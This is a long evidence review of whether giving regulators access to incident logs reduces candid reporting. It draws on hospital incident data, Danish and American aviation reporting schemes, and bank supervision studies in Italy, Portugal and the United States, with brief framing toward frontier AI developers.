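# Does regulator access to incident logs discourage candid reporting? The evidence from hospitals, aviation and banking, and what it implies for frontier AI developers

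## Who reads incident logs, and how candour can be measured

An incident log is an organisation's internal record of errors, failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Hospitals, airlines, banks and frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, all keep such logs. Regulators want to read these logs because near misses are often recorded nowhere else. Critics argue that staff will stop reporting candidly once regulators can read them. A candid report is prompt, complete and frank about causes, including the writer's own role.

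### From the witness to the courtroom

The path of a report is easiest to follow in civil aviation, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) sets out each step. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who learns of an event that may pose a significant risk has 72 hours to report it, normally to the employer. The employer stores the report in a database and then has 72 hours to pass the details to the national authority, or to the EU's aviation safety agency if that agency certified the company. If the employer's analysis finds a safety risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and final results, in principle, within three months. The authority keeps its own database and sends the reports on to a European repository that every aviation safety regulator in the Union can search. The public sees totals and trends in a yearly review.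 The regulation leaves much of what courts may do with a report to national law.

Before an incident report reaches a regulator, an employee must decide whether to write it, and the organisation must decide what to pass on. Washington State University's *Accident Under Reporting and Safety Climate*, a summary of research on workplace injuries, makes the same distinction between individual-level and organisational-level under-reporting. The "chill" that critics predict could occur at either stage, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, immunity for pilots does little to reassure an airline that fears losing its operating licence.

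American hospitals lose reports at both points. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services identified harm events among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, then checked whether the hospitals had recorded them. Its report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that they had missed about half. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) gives the sample as 266 events, on which 154 hospitals returned surveys. Of these events, 49% appeared in no incident reporting or surveillance system, and it was unclear whether another 16% did.

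A companion memorandum, the Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, covers the organisation's decision whether to report an event externally (CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare). Hospitals had captured 94 events. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. Fifteen events are too few for a reliable percentage, but hospitals clearly failed to report much of what the law required.

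Both gaps may have causes other than fear. In many cases hospital staff did not consider the event to be harm, or said they did not normally record events of that kind, and the HHS Office of Inspector General often traced this to narrow definitions. Anyone who attributes missing reports to a regulator's access has to rule out disagreement about what counts as an incident.

*Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) divides the path into finer steps, which it calls filters, following an Australian model. For a factory injury to reach the US national statistics, the worker has to notice the injury, connect it with the job, think it worth mentioning and tell the supervisor. The supervisor then has to believe the worker and enter the case in the log, and the statisticians have to select that log for their sample. Cases drop out at every filter, and those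 that get through are, in a phrase from the Australian work, "fewer and more severe".

Fear is one reason injuries go unrecorded at some of these filters. Azaroff and colleagues cite a survey of service workers in Baltimore hospitals, in which 42 of the 108 who had been injured in the past year had left at least one injury unreported. The most common reasons they gave were that they did not want their supervisor to think they were careless and that the injury seemed too minor. Higher up the path, the National Academy of Sciences found in 1987 that several of the largest US corporations had wilfully under-recorded injuries, partly to avoid visits from the workplace safety regulator. During some periods, the regulator had exempted firms with low recorded injury rates from inspection and focused enforcement on firms with high rates, so recording injuries honestly made a firm more likely to be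 inspected.

### Degrees of exposure

Reporting schemes can limit the risk to people who report in several ways. In a confidential scheme, the recipient knows who reported but may not reveal it. In an anonymous scheme, nobody knows who reported. A scheme is sanction-free if nobody may use a report to punish the person who made it, usually with an exception for intentional or grossly negligent conduct. Just culture is the wider principle that people should be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations but not for honest mistakes, whether or not anyone filed a report.

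The United States runs two aviation schemes that combine these protections differently. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, the space agency NASA receives the reports. The FAA, the aviation regulator, agrees not to seek them, and NASA agrees not to release them to the FAA. NASA (2021) states that the scheme is not an "accountability / enforcement system". The FAA grants limited immunity to people who file within ten days of the incident, and NASA removes identifying details before a report enters the searchable database.

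In the other scheme, an FAA official sits on the committee that reviews airline employees' reports. The members first see each report without a name, but the remaining details may identify the writer, and the FAA acknowledges that employees in newly established programmes may worry about enforcement. Although the official sees each report, FAA policy allows it to be used for enforcement against the writer only if it involves criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification.

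The table below ranks forms of exposure, mildest first, by how much the individual writer stands to lose, and shows how European Union aviation law treats each. The order is approximate, and would differ for the writer's company, which may well fear the press more than a disciplinary hearing.

| Form of exposure | Consequence for the writer | Position in EU civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised totals | Nobody can identify a person or a company | Each state must publish them yearly |
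| Anonymised single reports | Colleagues may recognise the event | States may publish them |
| Regulator reads reports without names | Officials know the event and often the company | The normal arrangement; national databases hold no personal details |
| Regulator reads the internal log with names, for instance during an on-site inspection | Officials can question the writer | Names normally stay with designated staff at the employer |
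| Public disclosure to press, patients or customers | Loss of reputation, and an invitation to sue | States and companies may release reports only for safety purposes |
| Disciplinary or licensing proceedings | Loss of job or licence | No use against the reporter, except for wilful misconduct or the gravest negligence |
| Civil claims | Damages | National law decides; third parties keep the right to sue |
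| Criminal evidence | Loss of liberty | National criminal law prevails; states may extend the protection |

Protection is strongest in the middle rows of the table and weaker at the bottom, where the writer has the most to lose. States must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report, but national criminal law overrides this duty too.

### Why counts mislead

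Comparing the number of reports before and after a regulator gains access is not a reliable test of the critics' claim, because that number equals the number of incidents multiplied by the reporting rate, the share of incidents that somebody reported. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents in a year and staff report 10% of them, so the log holds 100 reports. The next year care is safer and staff are more forthcoming, with 800 incidents and a reporting rate of 15%. The log now holds 120 reports, a fifth more than the year before, even though incidents fell by a fifth. A falling count is also ambiguous, since it may reflect safer work or frightened staff.

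Hospitals almost never know how many incidents actually occur, which is the denominator needed to calculate a reporting rate. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*, a study of a reporting tool in an emergency department, gives the lack of this figure as its most important limitation. The study could only compare reports with patient visits.

*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined nearly 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals. The hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005 and about 1.09 million in the last year of the study. That growth mostly reflects the spread of the reporting system rather than an increase in danger. The study also compared hospitals by their number of reports per 100 admissions, which it calls the reporting rate,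 although this is not the share of incidents reported. The rate was not significantly related to mortality or patient satisfaction. The paper advises against judging a hospital's safety by this rate, a practice the English hospital regulator followed at the time.

Staff surveys in the same study give some evidence on the other factor. Hospitals whose staff said that management kept reports confidential filed somewhat more of them (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match), and hospitals that staff described as punitive filed somewhat fewer (−0.18). Both correlations are weak, and we cannot tell from them whether confidentiality led staff to report more or whether hospitals with a habit of reporting also happened to treat people well.

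In ten Dutch care homes, reported medication incidents seem to have risen while the underlying risk fell. *Understanding the impact of supervision on reducing medication risks* (Vermeulen, Kleefstra and colleagues, 2017) examined these homes, which the national health inspectorate had visited. Inspectors found risks in 52 of the 115 items they assessed in 2010 and in 20 a year later. The share of residents for whom homes reported a medication incident jumped between 2009 and 2010. The case is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement, because the periods overlap only in part, the sample is small, and three of the four authors worked at the inspectorate.

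Managers can also raise the number of reports by setting targets for it. *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?*, a study of the shipping industry, notes that some organisations do this and that crews may end up "reporting for the sake of reporting".

### Measures that come closer

A more direct method is to compare the log with a source that does not depend on anyone choosing to report. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) did this in 14 Dutch hospitals. Physicians had reviewed a sample of 5,375 patient records from 2004 and found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care rather than illness. The researchers then looked for the same events in staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. They found only 18 of the 498 events in any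 of these sources, including 10 (2%) in staff reports. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review with a similar result, in which voluntary reporting found about 4% of what reviewers find when they search records for warning signs such as an abnormal laboratory value.

These figures measure coverage of one type of event and are not a score for honesty. The search covers only events that injured someone, so it excludes near misses and the harmless departures from procedure that staff often report. Among the Dutch patients with an adverse event, the researchers found 83 reports and complaints, of which only 23 concerned that event. Some reports also can't be matched. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues excluded 1,236 of 10,668 reports because they were anonymous, related to no particular patient or concerned the previous year, so a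 hospital with an anonymous scheme will appear to report less than it does. Still, an independent register is the only one of these measures that can show how many events went unreported. An audit of Norwegian obstetric units uses the same kind of comparison, and a statistician can also use the overlap between two independent sources to estimate how many incidents both missed.

The mix of severities can be measured from the log alone. If the filter model is right, fearful staff should leave out minor events and near misses first, since these are the easiest to hide, and severe cases should make up a larger share of the log. In the English data 70.3% of incidents caused no harm and 0.9% caused severe harm or death, which gives a baseline for detecting such a shift. But the reporter chooses the severity label, and the mix depends heavily on who is reporting. Howell and colleagues found that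 the odds of reporting a death were about three times as high for doctors as for other staff, while pharmacies were especially likely to report near misses. A reporting campaign among pharmacists would therefore change the mix without making anyone more candid. The Dutch hospital data don't clearly support the model either. Reported events were somewhat more severe on average than unreported ones (5.33 against 4.49 on a seven-point scale), but only 18 events were reported, so the difference could easily be chance.

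A long delay between an incident and its report can be a sign of hesitation, as when an employee waits to see whether anyone noticed or a lawyer reviews the draft. Delays can be compared with legal deadlines, such as aviation's 72 hours. But delay can be measured only for incidents that are eventually reported, so a ward where reluctant staff never report may look faster than one where they hesitate and then do. The data are also often incomplete. About 15% of the English reports, for example, lacked the date of the incident.

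The wording of the reports is the evidence most directly relevant to the dispute. A reader can score whether an account names a cause, mentions what the writer did and gives enough detail for someone else to act on. Howell and colleagues suspect that the true value of the English reports lies in their free text, though they analysed only the fixed categories. A scorer cannot detect an omission without a second account of the same event, so fluent self-criticism may score well even if it leaves out embarrassing details.

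### A simple decision rule

The following rule is an illustration and not an estimate of how real employees behave. Suppose that a person who has seen an incident reports it when

b + q·c > p·s

Here b is the benefit of reporting (the hazard gets fixed and the reporter has a clear conscience), p is the chance that a report leads to punishment, and s is the size of that punishment. q is the chance that someone discovers a concealed incident, and c is the penalty for concealing it.

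Suppose b = 1, p = 0.1, s = 20, q = 0.05 and c = 50. The left side is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and the right side is 2, so the person reports. Without the risk of discovery, the person would keep quiet, because the benefit of 1 is less than the expected punishment of 2. If p rises to 0.3, the right side becomes 6 while the left side stays at 3.5, and the person keeps quiet. Reporting resumes only if 1 + 50q exceeds 6, which requires q to rise above 0.1, twice its former value.

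Giving a regulator access to the log can raise both probabilities. Officials may act on what they read, which increases p. They may also find omissions by comparing the log with other records or questioning staff, which increases q. People who expect access to discourage candid reporting assume that p rises more, while those who trust inspection think q does. A third group holds that the outcome depends on what officials are allowed to do with a report, because a legal bar on punishment keeps p low however much they read.

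European Union aviation rules affect both sides of the inequality. They limit how a report can be used against its writer. They also withdraw protection from anyone mentioned in a colleague's report who had a duty to report the event and intentionally failed to do so, and that person then faces penalties. In the American workplaces that Azaroff and colleagues describe, by contrast, workers repeatedly risk adverse consequences by reporting, while systems for checking that cases are recorded are weak or absent, so p·s is high and q·c is close to zero.

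The benefit b deserves more attention than its value of 1 suggests. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identifies lack of feedback, pressure of work and a punitive culture as deterrents. The first two make a report less worth the trouble even where nobody fears punishment. The organisation faces the same kind of inequality when it decides what to pass on, but the terms have different values. An inspection may make concealment riskier for management while a nurse's chance of punishment still depends mostly on the head of the ward.

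The rule also leaves out an option between full reporting and silence. An employee can file a short, vague report that mentions the event but omits the cause. This removes most of the risk of being accused of concealment and gives a disciplinary panel little evidence to use against them. A count of reports would not detect the missing detail.

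## The view that outside access suppresses reporting

Nurses' organisations, pilots' and controllers' associations and hospital managers have all argued that staff report less, and less frankly, when outsiders can read their reports. When a court convicted the former nurse RaDonda Vaught over a fatal medication error, the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN, 2022) warned that punishing errors "drives problems into the shadows". SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) draws on an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair. It explains that aviation staff may not report if they risk punishment, and that this "reluctance to incriminate oneself is part of human nature". Denmark's transport minister, Jacob Buksti, told parliament in January 2001 that "if there is no confidentiality, we cannot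 get the reports", according to the official record (Folketingstidende, 2001).

The argument has four premises. A candid report incriminates its writer. An authority that promises restraint may break its promise, or a court may force it to. Staff hear about it when that happens. A near miss usually leaves no trace, so nobody notices when staff stop reporting them. If all four premises hold, a regulator who gains access to a log will know less than before without realising it.

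### What happened in Denmark in 1997

In the 1990s, Danish pilots reported irregularities during their flights to the civil aviation authority, often without being legally required to. They had no protection from prosecution or from the release of their reports to the press, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation body.

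In the autumn of 1997, journalists used the freedom of information act to obtain reports from one Danish airline, and the airlines protested. Christensen (2007), the aviation authority's director of quality and analysis, adds in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that the accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information, and that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 figure. The government published the yearly counts of pilots' reports in its notes to an aviation bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (Folketingstidende, 2000).

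| Year | Reports from pilots at Danish airlines | Share of the 1996 number |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 356 | 100% |
| 1997 | 205 | 58% |
| 1998 | 179 | 50% |
| 1999 | 139 | 39% |

The authority did not believe that irregularities had become rarer to the same degree. It attributed the fall in reports solely to pilots' fear that it would have to release them.

The timing does not fit a single cause. In 1996 pilots filed about 30 reports a month. At that rate they would have filed about 237 by the end of August 1997, but they filed only 205 in the whole year. Unless pilots normally file most of their reports late in the year, reporting had already slowed before the press obtained anything. Some pilots may have heard of the request while the authority was still considering it. If not, something else was reducing the count, and the yearly totals do not show what it was. The disclosure better explains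 the later decline of a further third between 1997 and 1999.

Even that later decline is evidence about public disclosure, not regulator access. The aviation authority had been reading these reports all along, including in 1996, when pilots filed more of them than in any of the next three years. Journalists gained access in 1997. The figures cannot show whether the authority's access had discouraged anyone, because they include no period in which pilots reported only to their airlines.

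They also cannot separate fear of embarrassment from fear of punishment. A pilot whose report reached a newspaper might also face prosecution. In the 2001 debate, Klaus Kjær of the Danish People's Party said that controllers and other staff had hesitated to report because they risked prosecution, and that Denmark therefore received very few reports compared with other countries. Parliament passed a law later that year that dealt with both fears, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

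Unlike the pilots, the accident investigators were not confessing to anything, but the notes to the bill in Folketingstidende suggest a reason for their reaction. Danish law bound the investigators to secrecy, but this duty did not cover information they passed to the aviation authority, where officials had to decide document by document what to release. The government feared that pilots and airlines would tell the investigators less if they lost trust in that secrecy. One public body may therefore withhold information from another to protect its own sources, and immunity for individual reporters would not solve that problem.

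### How well the premises hold

Only some candid reports incriminate the writer. The Danish government expected that many of the events on its list would involve no rule violation, since some happen by chance. An airport employee risks little by reporting a broken landing light, but a pilot who reports straying from the planned altitude may be admitting an offence. *What Is the Relationship*, a thesis from Lund University, links firmer use of the penal code in aviation to less willingness to report in some fields.

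Hospital staff who write reports also have to consider lawsuits. *Patient Safety and Quality* (Hughes, 2008), a handbook for nurses, notes that detailed error reports make staff vulnerable to legal action over events they could formerly have concealed. If legal risk is what deters them, access should reduce reports of their own errors and leave reports of faulty equipment largely unaffected. The Danish totals do not separate these two kinds of report, so they cannot confirm this.

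A report that is harmless to its writer may still hurt the employer. Kjær told parliament that people had held back reports of birds striking aircraft because they feared the reports would harm the sale of Copenhagen Airport. He gave no figures, but his example is a reason to think that immunity for pilots may not be enough to ensure candid reporting.

How much immunity staff need is in dispute. The Danish air traffic controllers' association wanted immunity for every unintentional error, including errors that nobody had a duty to report. The minister refused because this would have exempted everyone from punishment except in cases of intent or gross negligence. Pilots' organisations asked for less. They wanted a clear line between events for the new system and events for the accident investigators, and no retroactive changes to the list of events. If staff are unsure which rules cover an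 event, they cannot know whether reporting it will protect them.

It is plausible that authorities may break their promises, but Denmark in 1997 is an awkward example, because the pilots lost a confidentiality that had existed only in practice, without any guarantee in law. The episode is more useful for showing how an authority can make a credible promise. Buksti explained that exempting the reports from the freedom of information act would not have been enough, because Danish officials may release more than the act requires. Only a legal duty of secrecy would let the authority assure pilots in advance that it would not hand over their reports.

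Two left-wing members, Margrete Auken and Søren Kolstrup, objected that this closed off public scrutiny altogether and asked whether anonymised reports could stay public. The aviation authority had considered the idea and rejected it. Danish aviation was so small that removing the names of the pilot and the airline would not hide their identities. Officials would also have had to delete the aircraft type, the flight number and the airports, leaving reports of little use for safety work. They would also have been unable to call the writer with questions. This answer is convincing for single reports in a small industry, but it doesn't apply to publishing analyses and trends, which the government intended to allow.

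There is some evidence that a breach of confidentiality at one airline can discourage reporting at others. The journalists obtained reports from one airline, but the number of reports fell in the total for all Danish airlines. Because the published figures combine the airlines, a collapse at a single large one could account for much of the drop. A breakdown by airline would show whether pilots at the others also stopped reporting.

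The strongest part of the argument is that nobody notices when near misses go unreported. Many irregularities happen in flight, where often only the pilot can see them. The Danish authority therefore doubted that penalizing pilots for not reporting would achieve much, because the chance that somebody else would report them was "extremely limited". Without confidentiality, it expected to receive mainly reports of events that others had witnessed, which it thought were few.

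If nobody can discover a concealed event, q is zero in the previous section's decision rule, and the person reports only when b > p·s. With b = 1 and s = 20, as before, a chance of punishment above one in twenty is enough to keep the person quiet. Raising the penalty for concealment makes no difference, because that penalty is multiplied by q.

Hospital staff may make a similar calculation. According to *Patient Safety and Quality*, fear of the consequences can lead clinicians to report an error only when it harmed a patient or when they could not cover it up. The handbook cites an estimate that near misses can be 300 times as frequent as harmful events, so many incidents could go unreported. But it also notes that clinicians may consider a near miss too unimportant to report. A log with few near misses is therefore weak evidence that staff are afraid to report.

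The premise needs two qualifications. First, the Danish authority noticed the drop in reports because it counted them every year, though it could not know which events were going unreported. Second, some near misses leave good records. When two aircraft come too close to each other, radar and voice recordings exist, and at least one pilot or controller besides the person at fault may know. Yet according to SKYbrary, in 2000 the Danish regulator, the air traffic control provider and the professional organisations all worried that these events were going unreported because staff feared sanctions. Recordings make discovery more likely only if somebody checks them against the reports.

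### Why NASA receives American pilots' reports

Two decades before the Danish disclosure, the United States faced the same problem in a form closer to regulator access, because pilots feared that the regulator itself would read their reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. According to Christensen, the crash led to the first American reporting system.

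The FAA launched a reporting programme in 1975, but it also enforced the rules and could suspend a pilot's licence. It concluded that more people would report to a body without those powers, and NASA took over in 1976.

The FAA thus gave up direct access to the reports because it expected to learn more without it. This is strong evidence that the FAA believed its access discouraged pilots, who had good reason to be wary, but it does not measure that effect. The FAA's programme was only about a year old when NASA took over, and the two arrangements never ran side by side, so any later growth in reports could also have come from publicity or from pilots getting used to reporting. A regulator's presence also does not always stop reporting, since airline employees report to the committees that include an FAA official.

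### What hospital leaders expected

The best-known support for this view in hospitals is an opinion survey that Joel Weissman of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in March 2005. According to HealthDay, the respondents were senior executives of 203 hospitals in six states, questioned in 2002 and 2003. Massachusetts and Colorado required hospitals to report incidents and allowed some information to be made public. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential. Georgia and Texas had no mandatory reporting laws at the time.

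The researchers asked the executives what effect a mandatory state system without confidentiality has. Most said it deters staff from reporting incidents to the hospital's internal system, and a majority thought it encourages lawsuits. Weissman told HealthDay that the executives felt such systems had "a chilling effect" on their hospitals' own reporting. The first answer matters more to the suppression argument because, if the executives are right, outside disclosure deprives the hospital, as well as the state, of information.

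However, the question described a compulsory, state-run system that made information public. Someone who disliked only the publicity would have given the same answer as someone who disliked the state's involvement, and Weissman's comments stress the executives' reservations about publicity. Like the Danish figures, the survey therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a regulator that reads reports and keeps them secret. Some of the executives' complaints were unrelated to fear. AuntMinnie's *Do hospital bosses live in terror of error reporting?* quotes the researchers' finding that hospital leaders considered state standards unclear about what to report.

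A more serious weakness is that the executives were giving their opinion of how other people behave. They do not write most of the incident reports, and the researchers did not compare their answers with counts from the hospitals' logs. AACN's warning is a similar prediction, made four days after the Vaught conviction, before anyone could have measured a change.

People's statements about their own conduct are not much more reliable. The survey also asked the executives about hypothetical incidents. Over 90% said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, but far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor one. When the federal Inspector General later reviewed real cases, hospitals had reported only five of 15 reportable events. These events differed in severity and came from other hospitals, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to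 justify caution about treating stated intentions as behaviour.

Experience with disclosure may also soften opposition to it. Executives in states with mandatory reporting were more supportive of nonconfidential systems than those in states without it, according to California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems*. Hospitals may have found the consequences milder than they had feared, or states may have passed these laws where hospitals objected less to begin with. A single survey cannot distinguish the two. Even in states with mandatory reporting, 51% of executives said the state should never release information about an error to the patient, 33% would allow it only in certain circumstances, and 16% thought the patient should always be told.

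The people who predict that outside access will discourage reporting often stand to gain from secrecy. A hospital that keeps its incident log confidential is harder to sue, and in the Danish debate Auken asked whether the proposed rules protected individual pilots or the airline industry. The prediction could still be right, but this interest is a reason to give more weight to what staff did after a disclosure than to what their managers or associations said staff would do.

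In November 2004, after Weissman's team had questioned hospital leaders in Florida, the state's voters amended its constitution to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents. Hospitals that had expected these records to stay confidential learned that a legal protection can disappear, which is a premise of the suppression argument. A researcher could test whether their staff then reported less by comparing internal reports from before and after the amendment with those of hospitals in a state that kept its records closed. The comparison would also need an independent review of patient records, like the one in the 14 Dutch hospitals, because report counts alone would not settle the question.

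## The view that inspection makes reporting more honest

Danish pilots could stop reporting with little risk of being found out. People who trust inspection see this as an argument for more checking. They think an organisation will report its failures honestly only if inspection makes hiding them risky.

Most of the evidence comes from banks, which have a strong motive to hide bad loans. When a borrower can no longer repay, the bank should classify the loan as non-performing and set money aside for the loss. This reduces its capital, the cushion of shareholders' money that regulators require it to hold. A bank can postpone recording the loss by lending the borrower more, so that the old loan doesn't go into default. Economists call this evergreening, and they call a borrower that survives only because of it a zombie firm.

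Stricter rules alone may make banks less willing to recognise losses. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, cites research on Portugal in which higher capital requirements gave banks more reason to avoid doing so. *Financial statements and reality* examines revisions to the quarterly reports that American banks file. Banks with new or emerging difficulties often significantly under-reported them, "intentionally or not", and examinations did much to uncover the problems. An examiner who corrects a figure may therefore have caught either a lie or an honest misjudgement.

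### What bank examiners may read

Italian banks send the Bank of Italy figures on their balance sheets and lending every month. Its inspectors also visit some banks unannounced to check those figures. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) describes what the inspectors can read about a borrowing firm: its credit application, the papers behind the bank's approval, the details of the collateral, any internal document about the firm, and its emails with the bank. Inspecting a small bank takes a team of about five people 66 days on average.

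The inspectors can also make the bank reclassify a loan, and for breaches of the law they can start the process of imposing fines or removing its directors. If they find a possible crime, the Bank of Italy alerts prosecutors, who decide for themselves whether to investigate. The bank's exposure is therefore much closer to the bottom of the earlier table than anything an American pilot faces when writing to NASA.

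But the public sees little of this. The Bank of Italy publishes its sanctions but keeps the list of inspected banks secret, even after the visits. American supervisors protect what they call confidential supervisory information. According to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), the term generally covers examination records and correspondence under the bank examination privilege, which lets supervisors resist handing such material to litigants. Under the existing rules of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, a bank must usually apply in writing and show good cause before sharing this information with an outsider, according to Dailey (2026).

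The usual defence of this secrecy is that managers speak frankly to examiners only if depositors, investors and litigants will not hear what they say. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, takes a similar position in *Bulletin 2026-37* (2026), where it treats protected dealings between banks and the agency as something that "underpins effective supervision". If the argument is right, the regulator's wide access is tolerable in banking because very little is disclosed to the public.

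There is some evidence that publicity is dangerous for a bank. *Observing Enforcement* (2020), a working paper by Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy, examines what changed when American enforcement orders became public. According to Chicago Booth's summary, banks whose orders were public improved their capital ratios but still failed 74% faster, or nearly nine months earlier, than banks whose orders had been secret. Managers therefore have good reason to want secrecy, but the result does not show whether they would withhold information from examiners without it, as defenders of secrecy claim they would.

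An article in Open Banker criticizes the secrecy, objecting that for decades the regulators alone decided when and how anyone could disclose examination material. In the summer of 2026 the FDIC and the OCC both proposed to relax their rules. The OCC would let banks share confidential supervisory information without prior approval in six circumstances. These include sharing with affiliates and with American service providers that sign confidentiality agreements, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). Even if the agencies adopt these changes, they will be a poor test of whether secrecy keeps banks frank, because the bank would choose whom to tell. The argument for secrecy rests on the fear that outsiders will read the material against the bank's wishes.

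A bank's incident log may not have this protection. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* points out that the OCC's proposed restrictions would not apply to information that a bank created for its own business purposes and not in response to supervision. An ordinary error log fits that description. The examiner's comments on the log would be confidential supervisory information, but the bank could not use the proposed rule to withhold the log itself from a litigant.

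### Hidden losses that inspectors found

Supervisors tend to visit banks that already look weak. If a bank reports more bad loans after a visit, the inspectors may have uncovered them, or the bank may have been getting worse anyway. A useful study has to separate these two explanations.

Passalacqua and colleagues relied on how the Bank of Italy chooses which mutual banks to inspect. Mutual banks are small lenders that by law lend mostly in their own area. Each year the Bank sets aside those that pass its standard tests, about 148 on average, which leaves about 143 eligible for a visit. A computer program ranks the eligible banks using supervisory data, the time since the last inspection, the bank's organisation and its region. Inspectors have time to visit about 77. The other 66 or so are also weak enough to be eligible, but go unvisited largely because their region has too few inspectors.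 The researchers argue that chance effectively decides which eligible banks are visited, and they compared the visited and unvisited banks, using inspections between 2010 and 2017.

After an inspection, the stock of bad loans on a bank's books was about 3.6% higher than the comparison with unvisited banks would predict. Bad loans here are those in the worst category, where the borrower is insolvent or close to it. Banks also increased the money they had set aside for losses on these loans by 3.8%. The paper also gives a larger figure of about 12% of the stock over four quarters, but it seems to reach this by adding up the same gap four times. The increase happened almost entirely in the first quarter, so a single rise of 3 to 4% is the safer reading.

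The comparison holds up well against the obvious objections. Bad loans followed the same path in inspected and uninspected banks before the inspections, and the two groups differed significantly only in profitability, which the researchers adjusted for. They also found similar results when they dropped the uninspected banks and compared banks inspected early in a year with those inspected later in the same year.

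Some doubts remain. The exact selection rule is secret, and the authors had no rankings for the unvisited banks. The supervisor also adds about seven banks to each year's plan by hand, sometimes because a whistleblower has reported a problem that inspectors would not otherwise have known to look for. If those banks stayed in the sample, they would probably push the estimate up, because the supervisor had specific reasons to suspect them. All four authors worked for the Bank of Italy or the US Federal Reserve, so supervisors were in effect evaluating supervision.

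After Portugal accepted an international rescue in 2011, supervisors inspected its eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets. They chose the groups purely by size, not because they suspected particular banks. Bonfim and colleagues studied two of these inspection programmes. The first, in 2012, covered loans to construction, real estate and related businesses, and the second, in 2013, covered corporate loans in all sectors. Auditors reviewed individual credit files, most of them for randomly chosen borrowers, and could also question the borrowers.

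The inspectors concluded that the banks had to recognise a further €861 million of losses after the first inspection and €1.1 billion after the second. Each sum was a little over 2% of the lending assessed. The work took 58 central bank employees and 289 external auditors a combined 153,000 hours. The loss figures are the inspectors' own, there was no comparison group, and valuing a loan during a recession is partly a matter of judgement. Still, in both countries people with access to the files found losses that the banks had not reported.

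*Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (Costello, Granja and Weber, 2019) studies how the strictness of US bank regulators relates to restatements, in which a bank has to correct accounts it has already filed. Many US banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and each gives the bank a confidential rating. A state regulator counts as lenient if it regularly rates banks more generously than federal officials rate the same banks. Because both supervisors rate the same bank, the gap between their ratings reflects the regulator's habits rather than the bank's condition.

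Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* describes a study of commercial banks from 2001 to 2010. Banks with stricter state regulators were significantly more likely to restate their accounts, and they reported lower income. The difference grew in 2007, as the housing crisis began, and faded after 2008, when lenient regulators also started to look harder. This timing suggests that strict regulators acted before the trouble was obvious to everyone. States differ in other ways too, and a strict regulator may happen to work in a state whose banks have worse loans, so the effect of strictness is harder to isolate than in Italy.

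Restatements are also an ambiguous sign of honesty, for the same reason that counts of incident reports are. If a strict regulator frightened banks into filing accurate accounts the first time, there would be fewer errors to catch and restatements might fall. Costello and colleagues therefore have good evidence that strict regulators correct more accounts, but not that the banks they supervise were more truthful in their original filings.

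Inspectors can sometimes have this effect without visiting. In *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied software that Brazil's central bank uses to help supervise banks. They found that when the software led supervisors to act, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak firms. The software needs other data to compare with a bank's figures.

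### Honesty beyond the files that inspectors opened

So far the evidence shows that banks correct their records when inspectors press them to. The view that inspection makes reporting more honest also needs evidence that the prospect of inspection makes organisations honest about matters no inspector has yet examined.

Bonfim and colleagues tested something close to this. The inspectors did not tell Portuguese banks to stop lending to any particular firm, so later lending was the banks' own decision. The researchers asked whether banks became less willing to increase their lending to zombie firms, which they defined as firms whose debts exceeded their assets. They simultaneously compared lending before and after the inspection, by inspected and uninspected banks, and to zombie and healthy firms.

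To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that after an inspection the inspected bank becomes six percentage points less likely to give a zombie firm more credit, and one point less likely to give a healthy firm more. The difference is five points. If the same difference at an uninspected bank is one point, the estimated effect of inspection is four points. This calculation removes the effect of a recession that hits all zombie firms, and of a shortage of funds that makes one bank cut all its lending equally. The paper also compares lending to the same firm by different banks, which removes the effect of changes in the firm's own demand for credit.

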